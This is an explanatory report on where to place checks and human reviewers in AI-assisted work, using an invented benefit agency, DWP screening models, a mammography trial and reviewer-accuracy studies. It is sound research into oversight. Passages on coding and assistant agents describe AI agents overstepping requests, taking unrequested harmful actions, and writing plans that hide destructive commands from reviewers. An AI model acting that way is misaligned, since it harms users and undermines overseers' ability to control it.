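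They then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited a picture and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end, with the mistake in the same place both times. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. People made more checks, but each took 38% less time because there was less to review.

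Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Every task compared had a mistake in it. When an agent makes no mistakes, the extra checks only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller. The model placed fewer checks when mistakes were less likely. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check at nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success or less, and a single check at the end when the chance was 99%.

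Like the older factory models, this one assumes that people recognise a wrong result. In 5 of the 40 runs in the first study, they failed to identify an error. In 3 of those 5, they saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find where it started.

For automatic checks at regular intervals, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a simple formula. Suppose a task has n steps, each with a probability ε of going wrong. A perfect check every k steps costs c times as much as a step, and if it finds an error the agent repeats all k steps. The expected cost, measured in steps, is:

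T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

If a check takes as much work as three steps and 1% of steps fail, checking about every 16 steps minimizes the total work. If only 0.1% of steps fail, the best interval is about 53 steps. So when an agent fails a tenth as often, the best interval is a little over three times as long.

Checking every step can add a lot of cost for little improvement, even when no person is involved. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without step-by-step checks. When a program chose among three proposed actions at every step, the agent solved 76.2% and needed fewer steps, but the total cost was 2.16 times as high.

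### Finding the steps where errors do the most damage

In the agency example, every error that reached step 5 cost the same £2,000. In practice, later steps correct some errors and make others worse. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured this in workflows where several AI steps pass results to one another. They used fault injection, which means breaking a system on purpose to see what happens.

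The researchers first ran each workflow normally and kept the final answer. Then they introduced a fault into one step by changing its instructions, removing information from earlier steps, or replacing its output with a faulty one. They reran the later steps and measured how much worse the final answer became. A step's vulnerability score is the average loss over many such faults. To keep the test realistic, they used each type of fault about as often as an earlier study of AI workflows had found it.

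Across more than 15,000 runs on over 100 workflows, Ro and colleagues found that the last step was the most vulnerable, because nothing after it could correct an error. The first step came next, since a misunderstanding there can affect everything that follows. Among the middle steps, those that combined the most inputs were the most vulnerable, while the number of later steps that used a step's result made little difference. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until they reach the limit on checks. This gave more accurate answers than placing the same number of checks at random or at even intervals. They tested this method on small models that are now old, and stronger models may be better or worse at repairing errors in the middle steps.

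The score measures the damage if a step fails but not how often it fails, so a designer also needs the failure rate. The benefit agency could plant errors in copies of 100 old cases and run them through a test version of its software. Suppose a misread payslip in step 1 changes the final payment in 90 of the 100 cases, but a wrong record match in step 2 changes it in only 10, because step 3 usually rejects a record with the wrong date of birth. If step 1 makes 100 errors in 10,000 real cases and step 2 makes 300, about 90 of the step 1 errors would change a payment, compared with about 30 of the step 2 errors. The agency should then check step 1 more carefully, even though it fails a third as often.

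Sherlock, Ro and colleagues' system, also runs later steps while a check is in progress and undoes them if the check fails. On one set of coding tasks, this cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 48.7%. The benefit agency could do the same only up to step 4.

A check is also more useful where evidence of the error exists. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A checkpoint at that stage could have caught these errors just by comparing the agent's conclusions with the information it already had.

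### Choosing checkpoints without reliable numbers

A new service has no error rates yet, and nobody may know how much harm its failures will do. Engineers then use hazard analysis, which starts from what could go wrong. In one common form, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the process step by step and lists the ways each step can fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likely frequency and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. It addresses the failures with the highest products first.

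The benefit agency might score a match to a stranger's tax record 8 for severity, 4 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 288. A misread payslip might score 6, 5 and 4, which multiply to 120. The first checkpoint would then go after the record match. But the scores are matters of opinion, and multiplying them can obscure how severe a failure is. A rare failure that leaves a family homeless (10 × 2 × 3) gets the same 60 as a frequent nuisance (3 × 5 × 4). A careful team therefore reviews the most severe failures separately, whatever their product.

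FMEA focuses on parts that fail, but some accidents happen when every part works as designed. In *Constraints and Controls*, Nolan (2020) retells a case from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in which a fighter pilot on a training exercise selected and fired a dummy missile, but the plane launched a live one. An antenna was in the way of the dummy, and the plane's software automatically switched to another missile when the chosen one was blocked. Leveson starts with the hazard, works out the conditions that must hold to prevent it, and then designs controls to maintain them. These controls include managers and regulators as well as software.

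System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) applies this theory by looking for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone takes it when they shouldn't, fails to take it when they should, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Here, the action to examine is suspending a payment. The agency could suspend an eligible person's payment, keep paying someone who isn't eligible, suspend a payment before the claimant's reply arrives, or continue a suspension after receiving proof of eligibility. The last of these calls for a checkpoint such as a daily search of suspended cases for new evidence, which nobody would identify from calculations about steps 1 to 4.

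STPA can produce an unmanageable list of unsafe actions. Harel (2026) objects in *STPD* that the number of possible unsafe actions grows rapidly with the size of the system, and that engineers can't foresee all of them at the design stage. Harel recommends a lighter version of STPA for services where failures are not catastrophic. The objection is weaker for a benefit agency, which has only a few actions that can seriously hurt anyone, than for a large network of machines that adapt to one another.

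Hazard analysis can identify the checks an organisation must have, but it doesn't show how many checks are worth paying for. The organisation can then use the recursion to place other checks around the compulsory ones. For example, to make a check after step 2 compulsory, the agency leaves out every C(i,j) that skips over step 2.

### What the cost models leave out

Mandroli and colleagues report that research on inspection planning has developed with little overlap with research on placing sensors to find out why defects occur. An early check may be worth more than the recursion suggests, because it makes it easier to tell which step went wrong. If that helped the agency reduce errors at step 2 from 3% to 1%, it would save £1.20 per case in repairs even under the cheapest plan, or £12,000 on 10,000 cases.

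Some checks are possible only at certain points. Trippi gives the example of an assembly that workers can easily test until someone fits its outer casing. In a service, the last chance to check is often just before a step that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues count only time in their model, but they suggest that future versions include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

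The models' results also depend on whose costs they include. In Mandroli and colleagues' survey, the costs of a defective product are the manufacturer's: repairs, replacements, fines, recalls and lost reputation. For the agency, much of the £2,000 is harm to the claimant, such as late fees, debt or a lost home. If the agency counted only the £40 of staff time it takes to correct an error after step 5, having no checks would cost £2.40 per case, less than the £3 price of a single check. Having no checks is the cheapest plan whenever the agency puts the cost of an error below £100.

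Factory models also commonly assume that customers can judge product quality perfectly. Someone who buys a broken radio will usually take it back, but if an agency underpays a claimant by £12 a week, the claimant may never find out, and the agency will record the case as correct.

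## Which cases should a checkpoint send to a person?

Unlike the items in the factory models, benefit claims differ visibly from one another. A renewal from a pensioner whose income never changes is less likely to go wrong than one from a courier with three employers. An agency can therefore send some cases to staff and let the rest through. It can choose which cases to send based on the stakes, the software's uncertainty, or a separate risk score, or it can choose them at random.

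### Four ways to choose

A checkpoint that selects cases by stakes sends staff those where an error would do the most harm, such as every proposed suspension. The rule is easy to explain and needs no statistics. However, it misses small errors that add up. For example, a claimant underpaid by £12 a week loses £624 in a year. It also fails when the error itself hides the stakes. If the software overlooks a newborn child, the payment stays the same and the case looks like a routine renewal.

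A checkpoint can select cases by uncertainty, sending a person those in which the software reports low confidence. This works best when the software is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence. But even perfectly calibrated software makes errors in cases where it reports high confidence. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in 9,000 cases and 89% in another 1,000. Staff who review only the 1,000 less certain cases will see about 110 errors, while about 90 errors in the other 9,000 go through unreviewed.

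A separate risk score is a second program's estimate of how likely a case is to be wrong. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-LiteMAS*, used a small model to screen the work of AI agents and passed only suspicious items to a larger model for a full review. The screen caught 91% to 95% of the errors, though the researchers had planted them. A score trained on past reviews is based only on errors that somebody found, so if staff never checked the record matches, its training data contains no known examples of bad ones.

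Random selection does not systematically exclude any kind of error, but it finds few errors for the work involved. It is more useful for measuring what other selection methods miss.

### Workload and remaining errors

Three rates determine how much work a screen creates and how many errors it leaves:

- The error rate, p, is the share of all cases that are wrong.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong cases that the screen flags.
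- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct cases that it flags.

With N cases, the screen flags Npd wrong ones and N(1 − p)f correct ones. Therefore:

Cases for reviewers = N × [pd + (1 − p)f]

Errors the screen misses = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose the invented agency has improved its software so that only 2% of its 10,000 monthly cases are wrong. A screen flags 80% of the wrong cases and 5% of the correct ones. It therefore catches 160 of the 200 wrong cases and misses 40. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct cases, so reviewers receive 650 cases, about a quarter of them wrong.

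Most of the workload comes from false alarms. If the agency halved its error rate to 1%, reviewers would still receive 575 cases a month. If it instead cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%, they would receive 356.

If staff have time to read only 300 cases, the result depends on which 300 they read. The figures in the table hold if staff recognise every error they see. The third row also requires the risk scores of wrong and correct cases to follow two bell curves of equal width.

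| What staff read | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All 650 flagged cases | 160 | 40 |
| 300 flagged cases, in no particular order | 74 | 126 |
| The 300 flagged cases with the highest scores | 129 | 71 |
| 300 cases chosen at random from all 10,000 | 6 | 194 |

Reviewing the cases with the highest scores first recovers much of the loss, but a better order would also consider the stakes. A case with a 2% chance of wrongly costing someone £800 in rent should be reviewed before one with a 10% chance of a £50 error, because the expected losses are £16 and £5.

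The agency also has to decide what happens to the 350 flagged cases that nobody reads. If it lets them through, it ignores errors that the screen caught. If it holds them for review, the queue grows by 350 a month and reaches 4,200 after a year, which is 14 months' work for the team. Most of the people waiting would have correct claims. Raising the threshold so that the screen flags only 300 cases avoids the queue, but the agency would then be openly accepting 71 misses instead of 40.

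### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

The agency can't judge its screen from the 160 errors that reviewers find. If the screen missed 40 others, it caught 80% of all errors, but if it missed 240, it caught only 40%. The reviewers' queue would look the same either way, so someone has to read cases the screen let through to estimate how many errors it missed.

A random sample of 500 from the 9,350 unflagged cases will contain about two errors (500 × 40/9,350 ≈ 2.1), while 500 flagged cases would contain about 123. Sampling unflagged cases is therefore a very poor way to find errors, but it gives a useful, rough estimate of how many the screen misses. Each error in the sample represents about 19 among all the unflagged cases, so two errors suggest about 37 misses. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 130, which puts the detection rate between 55% and 97%. In about one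 month in nine, the sample would contain no errors, and a manager might conclude that the screen was perfect.

By pooling a year of results, the agency could narrow its estimate to between 26 and 59 missed errors a month. It would by then have read 6,000 unflagged cases and found about 26 errors. Pooling works only if the software and the claims stay much the same. A team that can read only 300 cases a month could set aside 50 of them for the sample. It would then find about eight fewer errors each month and would need ten months to sample 500 cases.

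*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a sample of 100 items that includes two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testing the screen on a set with many more defects, such as 40, and then reweighting the results to match normal work gives a steadier figure, but only for kinds of error the testers already know about.

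The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) routinely reviews some unflagged cases. Since 2022 it has used a machine learning model to screen requests for advances, the loans that new claimants can live on until their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive a random selection of requests that the model rated low risk, along with the high-risk ones. They see no risk rating and do not know that the model made the referral. This lets DWP estimate how many fraudulent requests the model misses, and stops staff from treating every referral as probable fraud.

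### Fewer readers for low-risk scans

A large Swedish trial tested whether hospitals could assign radiologists according to risk. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas on the image. Even low-risk examinations therefore had a human reader, whereas 9,350 cases pass the benefit agency's screen unread.

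*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.031). Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, so about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

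The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew afterwards. Hospitals can use them to count possible misses because a tumour usually comes to light eventually. A benefit agency has no similar count, since an underpayment may never be discovered.

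There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or roughly 82 women and 93 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. The trial met that standard, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

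Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer. If every examination in the standard group was read twice, the average with AI would be 1.12 readings, so nearly nine in ten examinations would have had a single reader.

The trial is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, since few checkpoints of any kind have been tested in a randomised trial this large. It is weaker evidence for selection by risk alone, because the AI system both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The marks may account for much of the extra detection, while the risk score reduced the readers' workload.

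### When selection is itself a burden

Some reviews burden the person whose case is selected. A benefit claimant may have to find bank statements and tenancy agreements, and may worry about losing the money they live on, while a woman doesn't have to do anything extra when a second reader checks her mammogram.

DWP's Targeted Case Review programme checks existing claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) says the programme grew from seven staff in February 2022 to 3,100 in April 2024, with about 2,600 contractors added by January 2025. By March 2025 they had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 a review. In 2024–25, 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, so about four in five reviews found nothing wrong.

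In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The department said that staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the results were for different groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures, because DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the test, since a targeted review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not itself a fraud investigation, though a claimant who has to produce the same bank statements for either may not see much difference.

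DWP's case for reviewing claims rests on the size of the losses. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5% of spending on the benefit in 2025–26, down from 9.7% a year earlier. In defending its advances model, DWP argued that the alternative to using a model to choose whom to check would be to demand evidence from everyone, which would slow payments to legitimate claimants. Staff judged requests flagged by the advances model to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the random comparison sample.

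DWP's existing reviews leave room for better selection. DWP expected 24% of the claims it reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect, and its annual audit found the same share in a random sample. *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* describes a sample of around 12,900 claims across several benefits. That is only 0.05% of the total, but it is enough to estimate fraud and error because precision depends mainly on the number of claims sampled. The comparison makes random selection look better than it is, because the audit counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. A fair test would apply the same minimum to both and compare the money found per review.

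### Who gets selected

The fear of bias is reasonable given the record of the advances model. DWP found that the model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 to staff at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's referred requests. The model was sending staff too many older people with legitimate requests.

Whether the model treated nationalities equally depends on the measure. Staff refused similar shares of the requests it referred from UK and non-UK nationals, so by that measure it treated the groups equally. But it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they were more than twice as likely to go through an unnecessary check, with their request referred and then approved. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August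 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

People who reported an illness, a group that might need protection, fared better than others and were only 0.37 times as likely to be referred as those who didn't report one. DWP judged that concern about discrimination was minimal and decided to retrain the model. But its evidence has two large gaps. DWP had enough data to test only one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, which was age. It also treated refusal by staff as proof of fraud, so if staff were harsher on one group, the model would look more accurate for that group than it was.

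Those figures concern advances, where being selected was usually a small burden. The median delay for a request that the model flagged and staff approved was one day. A full review can take much longer. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman in Bristol whose first review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025. Her GP told DWP she was a suicide risk. DWP opened a second review less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six, and a third in November 2026. It has since apologised and told her she will face no more reviews.

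Her case is about the reviews, not the AI test, and one case can't show how common such distress is. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. The study raised significant questions about whether the process could stay fair as it expanded.

A risk score can make the same people more likely to be reviewed repeatedly. In the invented agency, the screen flags 490 correct cases a month. If these fall on different people by chance, 46% of claimants with correct cases will face at least one needless review in a year. If the score depends on something that rarely changes, such as self-employment, the same 490 people could each face 12 needless reviews a year. Requiring six months between reviews would limit each person to two a year.

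The agency can include this burden when it sets the threshold. At the earlier costs of £3 for a check and £2,000 for an error, any case with more than a 0.15% chance of being wrong is worth reading. Even the unflagged cases average 0.43%, so an agency that counts only its own checking costs would want to review every case. If each review also costs the claimant £100 in time and worry, the threshold rises to about 5%, and under the bell-curve assumption the screen should flag roughly 650 cases. At £300, it should flag about 300. A check that uses only the agency's own records puts no burden on the claimant, so staff should do that first and ask for documents only if doubts remain.

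## How often do human reviewers catch errors?

The figures for the benefit agency's screen were calculated as if staff recognised every error they read. In experiments, people have caught between 14% and 88% of the errors in front of them, and much of that difference comes from the conditions they worked in.

### An experiment on approvals

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and nothing dangerous ran.

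Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

Adding the testers to the automatic check would have helped very little. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to spot. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped just under 90% of the dangerous commands.

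The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and used the result to justify making the automatic check the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to tiredness, since people who approve quickly also get through more prompts.

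Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. This is some evidence from real work, but a model graded the harm, and users in the two groups may have been doing different tasks.

Reviewers did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In one group, 34 people without a software background each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People blocked about 60% of these. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions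 overstepped the request. The 60% also partly reflects personal preference, since 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport, which some may have found useful.

### Fewer, larger questions

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's single permission prompts but 39% of its plans. This suggests they think harder about a plan, which they can compare with what they wanted, than about one command among hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of approving actions one by one, and lists reviewing plans before execution among the alternatives.

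A rejection rate doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Most single commands are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them could be nearly right. People may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they spotted a danger. To find out whether plan review catches more errors, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as the vendor did with commands.

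In Yan's study, people who were asked fewer questions blocked less overreach. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They got an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that saw every action, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan added later recruits to the rule-setting group, so the comparison was not fully randomised, but it is a reason not to assume that people will review more carefully when they are asked less often.

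An agent's plan can also mislead reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. A plan to "clean up old test data" looks harmless, even if the command that carries it out deletes live records. A sensible arrangement would have a person approve the plan, software check each command, and a person individually approve only the irreversible steps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

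### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is one reason human reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
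|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The same readers rated both kinds of case, so differences between readers can't explain the fall. However, the AI was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a very high rate, so the figures don't apply directly to a hospital.

Not every study finds this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker among experts doing a task from their real work than among online workers judging something they had no stake in. Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which social workers had an algorithm's predictions while deciding which child protection reports to investigate. The workers did not follow the predictions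 mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Notes of their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other information. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists also found more cancers when they had AI support.

Those results are a reason to hope that the developers in Claude Code's real sessions read more carefully than the paid testers. They don't justify expecting near-perfect review, though, because specialists doing their real jobs also often miss errors when errors are rare.

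Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists in a breast-screening service. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening, seven were found by all six radiologists.

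The radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference between the two readings. If anything, they had more reason to be careful in the first, when they thought the patients were real. Laboratory searches show the same pattern. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from 50% of images to 1%.

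A good screen therefore also helps reviewers by making errors more common among the cases they see. About a quarter of the benefit agency's flagged cases are wrong, compared with 2% of all its cases. By contrast, someone who has to review every command an agent proposes may see hundreds of harmless ones before a dangerous one.

Attention can also fade within an hour. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic tests, although the instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 of these errors. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

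Reviewers were more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes earlier evidence on whether time pressure makes reviewers miss errors as ambiguous, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. There is clearer evidence that reviewers correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. An agency that lets staff approve a suspension with one click but makes them fill in a form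 to refuse it should expect more wrong suspensions.

Reviewers also miss errors that their screen doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user asked to approve a routine-looking setup script can't see from the prompt what the script will do. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

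### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". When software does the routine work, people practise it less and lose the skill and the feel for context that they need to judge it. They are left with the rare and difficult cases, which they are now least prepared to handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

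The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next version, a tired reviewer's approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed output. Such output makes careful review even less likely.

According to the paper, authorising an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan, is different from assessing the pages a search engine returns. This is its reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results.

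In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners caught 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The evidence that overseeing agents destroys skill is weaker. For agents in particular, the paper relies heavily on self-reports and on early evidence about brain activity in people who write essays with AI. A convincing test would follow the same reviewers for a year or more and regularly have them work some cases without the software. The paper recommends such exercises anyway, and they would cost the benefit agency little.

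### Judging first

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer can compare the two. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment.

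Judging a case before seeing the software's conclusion takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through it. At 15 minutes each, the agency's 650 flagged cases would take about 160 hours a month. A quicker version would cover only the facts most likely to be wrong. The reviewer could type in the wage from the payslip before the screen shows the software's figure, and a mismatch such as £310 against £3,100 would be hard to overlook. This would also leave a record of how often the reviewer and the software disagree. The method would not help with a command that only the agent would have thought of.

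### Evidence that is cheap to check

Teaching people about AI errors may not be enough for them to catch those errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free answers.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial that gave some physicians a quick way to tell which advice to doubt. The 72 physicians worked through six invented cases with advice from ChatGPT, and in three of the cases the advice contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher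 than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain is useful but modest, and it depends on the other models detecting the error. If they miss the same error as ChatGPT, the light turns green and the physician has even less reason to check. Showing direct evidence is safer where it exists. For example, the benefit agency could show the payslip beside the wage the software read from it, and a coding tool could show that a command will delete 4,000 files.

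### Planting known errors

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

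Becker and colleagues also tested in four laboratory experiments whether planted targets make people better at finding real ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, where most of the planted targets were of one kind, detection of real targets of that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared among the planted ones. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the planted targets, which may explain these results. A benefit agency that planted only misread payslips might therefore help its reviewers catch more of those, but not a stranger's tax record.

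*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked, showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

Planted errors are more useful for measuring reviewers, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance, but it needs a fair number of them. If the benefit agency plants 50 errors and its staff stop 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, and the true rate is probably between about 45% and 74%. If they stop six out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Ten planted errors a month are therefore too few to judge one reviewer, although a team could pool its results over six months.

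The agency would have to prevent planted suspensions from reaching real claimants. Evans and colleagues kept their planted cases out of official reports and told radiologists that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal finding. Staff may also resent the tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, but acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

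### Limiting caseloads

Sending reviewers more cases can let more errors through if each case makes them a little less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of approvals for a coding agent. In the model, safety is highest when the agent sends some but not all of its risky actions to people. The model used real scored data but no human reviewers, so managers can't use it to work out how many cases are too many.

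The approval experiment suggests that 50 prompts in a session is already too many. But a limit alone would achieve little, because even if the testers had maintained their early catch rate of 17%, they would have approved five out of six dangerous commands. Breaks and rotation keep reviewers' attention from declining, but they can't supply missing information or make errors less rare.

### What a screen and a reviewer catch together

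When reviewers read only the cases that a screen flags, an error is stopped only if both the screen and the reviewer do their part. The combined catch rate is the product of the two:

Share of all errors caught = share the screen flags × share of those the reviewer stops

If a screen flags 80% of errors and a reviewer stops 60% of those, together they catch 48% (0.8 × 0.6). In the benefit agency, the screen flags 160 wrong cases each month and misses 40. Reviewers would stop 96 of the flagged cases and approve the other 64, so 104 of the 200 wrong decisions would go out, even though the screen and the reviewers each catch more than half of the errors that reach them.

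The agency could lower the screen's threshold until the screen flagged 95% of errors. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, it would also flag 20% of correct cases, and reviewers would have 2,150 cases to read.

| Arrangement | Cases to read | Screen flags | Reviewers stop | Errors caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 650 | 80% | 60% | 96 (48%) |
| Lower threshold, reviewers keep up | 2,150 | 95% | 60% | 114 (57%) |
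| Lower threshold, reviewers tire | 2,150 | 95% | 45% | 86 (43%) |
| Current threshold, better evidence for reviewers | 650 | 80% | 90% | 144 (72%) |

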